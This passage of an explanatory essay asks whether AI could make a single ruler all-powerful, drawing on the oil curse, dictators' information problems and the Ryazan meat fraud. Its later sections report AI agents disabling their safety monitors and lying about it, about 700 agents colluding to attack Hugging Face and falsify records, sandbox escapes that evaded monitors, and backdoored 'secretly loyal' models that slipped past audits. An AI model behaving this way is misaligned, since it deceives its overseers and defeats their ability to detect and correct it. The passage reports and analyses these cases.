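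A more serious objection is that oil's apparent worldwide effect may come from events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa. Most countries with very large oil incomes and no transition to democracy are in that region, though Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia are exceptions. Oil probably helps autocrats survive when their governments control the income, but the size of the effect outside the region is less certain.

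Strong democracies appear to be safer. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with combinations of similar countries that did not. Democracy suffered in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those where it was already well established.

A head of state gains little independence from a profitable AI industry if the companies keep the profits, much as governments gained little from foreign oil companies before the 1970s. That could change if the state nationalized the AI companies or taxed them heavily.

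### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil wealth doesn't always leave people poor. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries not previously rich in resources weakened democratic institutions, but also raised income per person, improved education and reduced infant deaths. *Position* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record, at least for Oman.

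Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series about AI replacing human labour, quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos rapidly expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

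Credible threats of revolt may explain the difference between the two men. Eibl and Hertog argue that such threats led most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, to build welfare states. Oil had freed these rulers from needing taxpayers, but they still had to fear their subjects. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have neither of these reasons to build clinics. Drago and Laine also doubt that concessions made under threat would last, since a ruler could withdraw them once the threat had passed.

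### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI will create an "intelligence curse". Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. If AI does the work instead, governments and companies will lose the economic reason to pay for schools, salaries and welfare.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seizes power. They think governments respond to citizens largely because they need their work, taxes and military service. The demand for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to expand schooling and political rights. Competition could now push one government after another to replace people with AI, and citizens might keep their votes while losing much of their influence. In the extreme case, power would pass entirely from humans to AI systems. No single person could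 then control AI either, so the argument better supports the claim that rulers will stop needing the public than the claim that one of them will gain sole control.

The argument is stronger for AI than for oil, because a ruler with oil still gains from productive subjects. Suppose a $10 million school adds $30 million to what its pupils will produce over their lives, and the ruler takes half in tax. He profits by $5 million however much oil he owns. If he refuses to build the school, he must have another reason, such as fear that educated people will demand a share of power. But if AI cuts the value of the pupils' future work by nine-tenths, the school adds only $3 million to output and brings him $1.5 million in tax, so he would lose money by building it even if he had no such fear.

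AI could also make a ruler less dependent on people than oil does for several other reasons. An oil state still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and serve in the army. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Drago and Laine point out that AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

Oil states also sell mainly to foreign customers, whose money comes largely from people who work. Drago and Laine argue that an automated economy could keep running even if its former workers could no longer afford to buy anything, because governments, companies and rich individuals could keep trading with one another in pursuit of their own goals, such as settling Mars. A sole controller would not need customers, because he could tell the machines what to make.

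*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, partly because it will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. This is plausible while the police and army are still human, but much less so once machines do the policing. A government could be in serious trouble if it automated offices and factories before its security forces.

Strong institutions can survive a change in where the government gets its money, which is the most reassuring part of the oil evidence. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one even though its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But a fully automated state would put more strain on institutions than oil did in Norway, where the government still relied on people for most of its work and got only about 30 percent of its revenue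 from oil.

### How much do governments still need workers?

Economists often measure the importance of work by labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century.

A fall in labour's share would not by itself show that AI was replacing workers. The share can also fall because profits rise in industries that employ few people, or because employees lose bargaining power.

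Labor's share of income is also a poor measure of how much anyone depends on workers. The enslaved people on a plantation received almost none of its income, but the owner depended on them completely. Similarly, if every American worker stayed home tomorrow, far more than 60 percent of the country's output would disappear. A better measure would be how much a government could still produce if most people refused to work, which today would be very little.

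Another indication is the share of tax revenue that comes from companies instead of people, which Drago and Laine suggest watching. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

### When people are not worth exploiting

Rulers have often abused people because they needed something from them. Leopold II's agents in the Congo forced people to collect rubber. If machines could have collected it more cheaply, Leopold would have gained nothing from forcing anyone to do it.

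In a much older example of the same logic, Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond what he ate to repay the cost of guarding him. Farming allowed a captive to produce more. Advanced AI could make forced labour unprofitable again, this time because machines would do the same work for less than the cost of feeding a person.

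Hadshar notes that autocrats restrict speech and torture dissidents partly to protect their power. A ruler who could never lose power would have no rational need to do either, although he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

Ending economic dependence lets rulers differ more, though it doesn't by itself make them crueller or kinder. In the tax example, any ruler who wanted as much money as possible would set the rate at 50 percent, whether he planned to spend it on hospitals or on conquest. He would also have to keep his people productive enough to pay. A ruler whose income came from machines could tax people at 100 percent, give them everything they needed or neglect them, and his income would hardly change. Who held power would therefore matter more, because economic pressure would no longer make different rulers behave alike.

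### What the machines would still need

An automated economy would still depend on physical resources. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, computing power, data centres, factories and robots to keep their value, because nobody can carry out large projects without them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of their series, likewise stresses that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money.

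If a country replaced 50 million workers with 50 million robots that each drew 500 watts around the clock, the robots would need 25 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of 25 large nuclear reactors. The data centres that controlled them and the mines and factories that supplied their parts would need more. Some of the chips might have to come from abroad, which would give foreign governments leverage over the ruler.

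Building all this takes time, even with superb designs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts explosive industrial growth once AI can do researchers' work. But it predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, while fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments will speed up less. So AI could replace a ruler's accountants years before it replaces his miners.

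How long a ruler would still need human workers depends heavily on how fast robots can be built. If a country's robots can do 1 percent of its physical work, their number must double between six and seven times before they can do all of it. That takes nearly seven years if the number doubles every year, about thirteen if it doubles every two years, and twenty months if it doubles every three months. For most of that time the ruler would still need millions of people, though fewer each year, and those people would keep some bargaining power.

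After that, shortages of energy and materials would limit what he could build, but they would give ordinary people leverage only if those people controlled the supply. Shortages could also put people in danger, because a ruler who had no use for their labour might still want the land they lived on and the electricity they used. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, leaving people unable to afford necessities even while the economy grew fast.

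## Would AI give a ruler the information that past rulers lacked?

A ruler with obedient machines and plenty of electricity could still fail because he didn't know what was going on. Past rulers were often badly informed because their subjects hid what they thought, their officials sent false reports, and nobody could gather everything that farmers, shippers and shopkeepers knew. AI might help with all three problems, but not equally.

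### Why frightened people are hard to read

In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that almost everyone else was wrong too. The Shah's wife first heard of Ayatollah Khomeini in May 1978, and that spring Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would survive. In Russia in 1917, two days before the Tsar fell, his wife thought the protesters would probably stay at home if the weather were colder.

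The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think and do. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma. If a ruler frightens people into cheering, he can't tell which of them support him.

Kuran explains the surprises by preference falsification, which means expressing a political preference in public that differs from one's private preference. In his model, people want to be on good terms with the stronger side, but they also dislike being dishonest. Let $x$ be how strongly someone privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and $S$ the share of the public that he expects to support it openly. In a simple version where reputation and honesty count equally, he joins the opposition if

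$$S + x > (1-S) + (1-x), \quad\text{which means}\quad S > 1-x$$

Suppose everyone in a country has an $x$ of 0.9, so everyone strongly dislikes the government. If they expect no open opposition, nobody openly opposes the ruler, because 0 is below their threshold of 0.1. The ruler sees unanimous support. But if some small event makes people think that 11 percent of the public has turned against him, they all join the opposition.

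An AI system that could read everyone's private opinions would show a ruler that he was in danger. The timing of a revolt would be much harder to predict, because it depends on what people will come to expect of one another, which they don't yet know themselves. Kuran, in *Now out of Never* (1991), argues that East Europeans before 1989 had misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. He predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

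Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that autocrats try to find out what people think by setting up petition systems and quietly running opinion polls that only officials see. A poll can be designed to protect the people who answer it. Suppose each person secretly tosses a coin, says "I oppose the government" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 60 percent say they oppose the government, about 20 percent really do, but nobody can tell who they are. This works only if people believe that nobody saw their coin, and it would be hard to convince them of that if the government had a camera in every room.

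### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what the Chinese government gets from surveillance AI in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They searched a database of almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. They then used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to check whether local governments bought more after unrest.

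Security agencies bought more after quarters with more unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When there were 18 more incidents (one standard deviation), agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. So Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunderstorms, on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

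The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI had less unrest during weather that usually led to it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the effect probably isn't just due to some places being richer or more modern. Police forces with more AI also hired fewer new staff. Still, Beraja and colleagues don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

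Facial recognition can identify people who went to a protest, but it doesn't reveal what those who stayed at home think. It could also leave the central government knowing less. Some researchers argue that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local governments are doing, and a ruler who uses cameras to stop protests loses that source.

### When fear spoils the data

An AI system that looks for dissent usually has to learn from examples of it, and frightened people produce few. The political scientist Eddie Yang reports that, in an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued more broadly in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that an autocrat's AI may feed his own assumptions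 back to him, because few people are free to point out its mistakes.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how Chinese internet users exploit this weakness by replacing forbidden words with puns and cultural references. When people protested against Covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, the authorities were slow to respond. AI does the first scan, and human censors still decide the doubtful cases.

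As a Hong Kong democracy activist, Law has reason to look for weaknesses in the system, but he also gives an example of how fast it can be. In 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Someone then sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, and the colleague never received it.

Foreign data might fill some of the gap. Yang accepts in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable to AI that autocracies use for repression. Law thinks this data helps only partly, because political talk on X or Facebook differs from the coded language on Chinese platforms. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't solve the problem by themselves, and still describes it as a fundamental limitation in a 2025 conference talk, *The Limits of AI for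 Authoritarian Control*.

He may well be right about systems that learn what to censor from past censorship. His argument is less convincing for advanced AI, which could work out a new pun from its context, as Chinese teenagers do. It could also combine what people write with what they buy, where they go and whom they meet, and few people can fake all of that for years.

Cheap AI labour would also make it easier to follow up suspicions. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting against the ruler. A system detects 99 percent of plotters but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags about a million people, of whom only one in a hundred is a plotter. Human secret police couldn't investigate a million people properly, but AI investigators could. If each further check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of earlier checks, about half the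 people still under suspicion after the second check are plotters, and about 99 percent are after the third.

If the checks all relied on the same distorted data, Yang's problem would reappear. They would tend to flag the same innocent people, so three checks might be little better than one.

### The Ryazan meat campaign

Officials can deceive a ruler even when ordinary people have no part in it. In December 1959, officials in the Soviet region of Ryazan announced that the region had delivered 150,000 tons of meat, about three times the previous year's total. It had actually delivered about 60,000 tons.

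*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) draws on party archives to show that the promise made by the regional party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, came partly from above. In the usual version of the story, Larionov made it recklessly and Khrushchev believed him. At the end of 1958, Ryazan's party conference agreed to deliver 75,000 tons, which was already 50% more than the official plan, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev to tell him. Three days later, one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived with a request for 150,000 tons, supposedly from Khrushchev himself. Larionov agreed, and within days the new target was on the front page of Pravda.

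By October the region didn't have enough cattle left to meet the meat target. Larionov's staff telephoned district secretaries in the middle of the night to demand more, and took animals from farms and private households. When a senior accountant mentioned fraud, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window.

To make up the shortfall, officials bought meat in neighbouring regions, and even in Moscow shops, and delivered it as Ryazan's own. They counted animals that were still on the farms, and some that didn't exist. On paper, farms also bought meat back from the village cooperatives and delivered it again, using fake receipts.

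Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region under heavy pressure to produce meat.

| Tons of meat claimed in 1959 | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in | 39,500 | 37,000 |
| Animals counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Fake receipts | 16,800 | Under 1,000 |

Fear gave Ryazan's officials a reason to lie, but to do it on this scale they also had to trust one another. Larionov had protected and promoted the same district secretaries for years. Kirov's party secretary was, if anything, more of a bully than Larionov, but he sacked so many officials that the rest never learned to trust one another, and few would risk forging documents together. Mark Harrison, an economist at the University of Warwick, also finds that accounting fraud in the Soviet economy commonly involved conspiracy.

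Officials in Moscow had several chances to discover the fraud. In October 1959 a statistics official became suspicious when Ryazan delivered about 26,000 tons of meat in under ten days. He sent two inspectors, but Larionov had them recalled. The following April a procurement worker, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev describing the paper transactions and asking, "Where is the meat?" His district secretary gathered more than 60 signatures on a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down. When a similar warning came from another district, about 60 people signed a denial there too, and a senior official in Moscow later asked how he could have disbelieved so many comrades.

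The fraud collapsed in the summer of 1960. Ryazan had promised 200,000 tons of meat for that year after slaughtering hundreds of thousands of cattle, and deliveries reportedly fell to about 30,000. The scheme left the region's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. Larionov killed himself in September. When Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in 1964, his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, blamed him for the affair.

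AI could have exposed most of this fraud in days. Cameras could have counted the cattle, and software could have matched each receipt to an animal. An AI inspector also would have had no career to protect when Larionov telephoned. But the statistics official had noticed the problem without AI. Khrushchev had to want the truth, and he needed an inspector whom Larionov couldn't call off.

Better inspection doesn't always make officials honest, either. Suppose an official loses 10 if he admits missing a target and 30 if the ruler catches him lying. Lying is his better option unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three, and AI inspectors could easily raise it that far. But if the ruler punishes failure as harshly as fraud, an official who has missed his target loses nothing by lying, however good the inspectors are.

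A ruler could avoid this by replacing the officials with AI, although AI agents have sometimes misreported their own actions too.

### Would an AI adviser tell the truth?

Human advisers may flatter a dictator to keep their jobs or their lives. An AI adviser might flatter him even without those motives, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

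In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who used a flattering model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. They also rated the flattering model's answers higher and trusted it more.

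AI has improved a lot since then, and developers can train models to flatter less. The ratings are more worrying than the 50 percent figure, because a sole controller would choose his own AI adviser. If he tried several and kept the one whose advice seemed best, he could easily end up with one that flatters him, without meaning to.

Some people expect superintelligent AI to give a ruler the information that past rulers lacked, because they think such a capable system would flatter him only if he asked it to. This is plausible if its developers have managed to make it honest. Ability alone doesn't guarantee honesty, because a more capable adviser is also better at working out what somebody wants to hear.

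A careful ruler could guard against misleading answers by asking one AI system whether a region can triple its meat production, without revealing that he hopes it can, and then having a second system check the answer for mistakes. But a ruler like Stalin, who had his census officials shot, could have an honest AI adviser retrained.

### Is Hayek's problem one of computing power?

Even honest reports and honest advisers might still not give a ruler enough knowledge to direct a whole economy. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. For example, a shipper knows that a particular steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to become available. Much of this knowledge is useful only briefly. It also disappears when officials turn it into statistics, because they have to lump together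 things that differ in location and quality.

Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers worldwide then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though few of them know about the mine. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

Faster computers alone would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is getting the information. Hayek grants that if one mind had all the information, finding the best use of resources would be purely a matter of logic.

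Advanced AI would remove much of that difficulty where machines did the work. A robot that loaded a ship could report the empty space at once, and nobody would have to reduce its report to a statistic. Hayek advised leaving decisions to the man on the spot, but in a human economy that man has aims of his own. A ruler could keep control by putting a copy of the same AI in every port and warehouse, and each copy could act on what it observed while pursuing the ruler's aims. The copies would probably still use something like prices, since Hayek thought even a single controlling mind would need them to keep track of what was scarce.

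It is harder to find out what people want. Hayek says that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them, and often they don't know until they have to choose. Someone may not know whether she would give up a larger flat for a shorter journey to work until she has seen both flats and both rents. An AI system that had watched her for years might predict her choice better than she could. But it would have learned from her free choices, and if the ruler assigned everyone a flat, that evidence would gradually go out of date.

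A ruler who didn't know what his people wanted could give them money and let them choose, but he would have little reason to do so unless he cared what they wanted. If he wanted to cover the desert with statues of himself, he would need to know about quarries and concrete, and AI could provide that information. Knowledge of what people want, which would be the hardest for AI to collect, therefore matters most to a ruler who wants his people to live well.

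### Fewer mistakes and more effective rulers

Khrushchev wanted more meat, but his campaign to produce it destroyed the herds that would have supplied it. Better information could have prevented this, because nobody involved wanted it to happen. The same is true of other disasters to the extent that they came from ignorance. A ruler who would stop a famine if he knew about it would do much less harm with good information.

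AI might also make rulers more alike in competence. In Jones and Olken's model, this would reduce $\sigma_l$, the spread of quality among leaders. Suppose half the variance in leaders' quality comes from differences in what they know and how well they judge it, and AI eliminates those differences. The effect of a leader one standard deviation above average would then fall from about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth to about 1. Nobody knows the true share, and the calculation assumes that θ, the strength of a leader's influence, stays the same.

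But better information would probably raise θ as well, because a ruler who knows what is happening can get more of what he wants. Whether that increases or reduces harm depends on what he wants. In the earlier example, a paranoid ruler who acted on the first check alone would arrest about a million innocent people to catch 9,900 of the 10,000 plotters. With three good checks, he would arrest about 100 innocent people and still catch about 9,700 plotters. Far fewer innocent people would suffer, but his opponents would have almost no chance of removing him.

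## Would the AI systems do what their controller wants?

Khrushchev's meat campaign failed partly because officials in Ryazan looked after themselves while appearing to serve him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It is hard to get someone acting for you to do what you want when you can't fully observe them. Replacing the officials with AI solves this problem only if the AI faithfully does what its controller wants.

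Suppose a ruler orders his AI systems to end a dock strike. They might misunderstand the order and arrest the strikers when he wanted a pay deal. They might pursue a different goal, such as a good performance score, and report that the strike is over while ships are still waiting. Or they might serve someone else, perhaps the company that built them, and let the strike continue because it weakens the ruler. A clearer order would prevent the first problem but not the other two.

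### Agents that weakened their own monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks by themselves, had weakened the software that monitored for misbehaviour. Zorz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that a researcher had asked one of them to gather employee feedback from the chat app Slack without posting anything there. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent had to work out whether this ban also covered automatic alerts to staff. It decided that the ban didn't, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts turned off, so no human heard about the problems the monitor kept recording.

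The other agent was copying code from one project to another and had been told never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subordinate agent, it loosened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The user later asked whether it had removed the monitor, and it falsely said no.

In the Slack case, the agent seems to have misread a ban on messages, applying it to alerts that the researcher probably didn't mean to include. The other case also began with a loose reading, but that doesn't explain the false denial. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but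 said it had no "satisfying explanation" (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)).

One way to find out would be to test whether agents remove a safety monitor more readily than equally inconvenient software unrelated to oversight. Zorz reports that OpenAI plans to run paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. OpenAI has seen several other agents launch programs with monitoring switched off, but so few cases can't show how often this happens.

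### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In a larger incident in July 2026, agents pursued a goal of their own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Many of those that misbehaved had a task that a fault in the test made impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

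In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but might give the others useful information.

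This cooperation would worry a ruler more than the cheating. A human plotter has to offer a minister money or a better post, but these agents joined a forbidden project without any such offer, and some risked their own chance of success for it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack quickly took part. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

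Still, the agents were trying to get passing scores rather than power. At least a fifth of those studied showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. So the incident shows that AI agents can organize against their operator's wishes, but we can't infer from it how likely an army of robots would be to do the same.

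The problem has occurred at more than one organization. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, agents taking a hacking test went beyond their task and acted against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A would-be dictator could also be the victim of such a failure. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears to share his aims. The coup could succeed, and he could rule for a while before the AI took power for itself.

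### Harder to watch

A ruler might put up with some disobedience if he could spot it in time. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by checking what it does and reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned in December 2026 that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

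One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

The institute also told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly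 all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

These tests measure whether a model can avoid a monitor when told to, not whether it would try to without being told. OpenAI makes this point about Astra, whose ability to evade monitoring appeared largely in tests that instructed it to. Across OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore become both more obedient and harder to monitor. A ruler with such a model would face fewer betrayals but would be less likely to notice one.

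Monitoring AI systems through their written reasoning will probably keep getting harder. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without writing, while later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. They call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

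### Systems that answer to someone else

An AI system could also be fully obedient to the wrong person. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for a system that appears to serve an institution while it advances someone else's interests. In one of its scenarios, the head of a US national AI project secretly makes every new system loyal to him. The armed forces then buy drones and robots that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the robots surround the White House. Until then, the president seems to command a very powerful army, and anyone measuring his influence would credit him with power that the head of the project holds.

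Researchers have already built a small-scale version of a secretly loyal AI. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training data included conversations in which the user's views were harmless or would help a different politician, so that the models learned not to encourage the user in those cases.

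In new test conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time when they were supposed to. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations when the user's views didn't fit, and at most once in 100 when the politician was someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models and starting sentences for them to finish. They found nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, no single method succeeded more than 17 percent of the time on the three main models. An automated auditing agent also failed to tell the altered models from normal ones unless it had both the name and the trigger.

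An auditor could instead test each possible beneficiary with each possible trigger. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger think a broad search like this would take too much computing to be practical, though a ruler with enough data centres might manage it. He would then need to be sure that the AI doing the search was not loyal to someone else.

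Checking the training data worked better. When one in eight training examples was corrupt, a second AI model reviewed 100 examples and gave seven its highest level of concern. Five of those seven were corrupt. When one in 32 was corrupt, the model flagged three examples and was right about one, which would be enough to start an investigation. However, an attacker might be able to disguise the corrupt data, and a ruler who buys a finished system may never see what its developer trained it on.

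These were small models with a narrow loyalty, and encouraging an extremist is much easier than secretly preparing a coup. Lamerton and Roger also didn't examine the models' internals, which might have exposed the loyalty. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major AI system, because the work would involve too many people. That protection would disappear if AI did the developers' jobs. A chief executive could then order obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors.

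A head of state who depends on somebody else's AI faces the risk that it has hidden loyalties. Earlier rulers faced the same risk with human officers, but the officers' loyalties differed, so a plotter had to win them over separately. With AI, a plotter may need to corrupt only one model, because copies of it could make up a whole army.

### Rules that tell AI to refuse

A developer might also build AI that openly refuses some orders. Forethought recommends that developers add rules against helping with coups to their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. This would, in effect, let AI systems refuse orders as Ceaușescu's soldiers could.

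Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. It also tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if the request comes from Anthropic, which matters if the person trying to take control runs the company.

OpenAI's Model Spec is broader. Its 2025 editions ruled out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The October 2026 edition makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Such boundaries probably protect better against a customer than against whoever controls OpenAI.

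Each company writes its own document and can rewrite it. A rule that binds the company's leaders in today's model may be missing from the next one, and Forethought notes that employees already have access to versions with few safeguards. A government that took over a company could also order a new version. The rules are most useful if other people can see when they change and object before the new model is in use.

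It is also hard to write a rule that works in a crisis. Two courts may disagree about who is president, and an AI system may not have enough information to judge. A leader could use AI to prepare a convincing legal argument for his orders. Forethought gives the example of a company that uses AI systems as engineers. Its managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity, so the systems follow every legal instruction. They would obey unethical orders that no law forbids, possibly including an order to give the next generation of AI systems a secret loyalty.

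Today's military AI systems only follow instructions and leave their human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. A robot that could prevent a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order that an officer insists is legal, and armies may not want to buy such a robot.

Building refusals into AI systems is mostly a way to stop someone from becoming a sole controller. A person who was already a sole controller would, by definition, have systems that nobody else could overrule, and could have the refusals trained out.

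### One person and a million agents

Suppose a ruler has faithful AI and makes one decision a minute for sixteen hours a day, or 960 decisions a day. If he has a million agents that each make 100 choices a day, he personally makes about one choice in 100,000. The real share could be even lower, since Forethought thinks AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI became as efficient as the human brain.

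The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how limited people's capacity to review AI agents' work is. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions. They handed much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", which cost around $400,000 in computing credits. Their automated search for agents that had faked parts of their records missed several cases.

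A ruler would have to delegate in layers, and his instructions could change on the way down. If he instructs ten agents, each of those instructs ten more, and so on, he needs six layers to reach a million. Suppose each handover preserves a restriction 99 percent of the time and nobody restores it once it is lost. The share of agents at the bottom that receive it is

$$0.99^6 \approx 0.94$$

so nearly 59,000 agents would work without it. He could attach his original words to every task, but that might not be enough. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor had received a clear instruction and loosened it anyway.

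The controller would give no instruction on most matters. If he orders a new city, he may choose the site, while the systems decide how wide the pavements are and how far people live from a doctor. The systems would make these choices by default, following habits they learned in training. Another controller with the same systems might get similar details. That part of the result wouldn't be a leader effect, and the people who trained the systems might have more influence over it than the controller.

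But the number of decisions he leaves to others is a poor measure of how much influence he loses. Mao didn't supervise every commune during the Great Leap Forward, but a few of his decisions changed what happened in all of them. A sole controller could similarly decide whether to start a war and leave the rest to his agents. Much would depend on which questions reached him. If AI systems chose the 960 decisions he saw each day, their defaults would also affect what he thought he needed to decide.

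### Could AI be more faithful than a bureaucracy?

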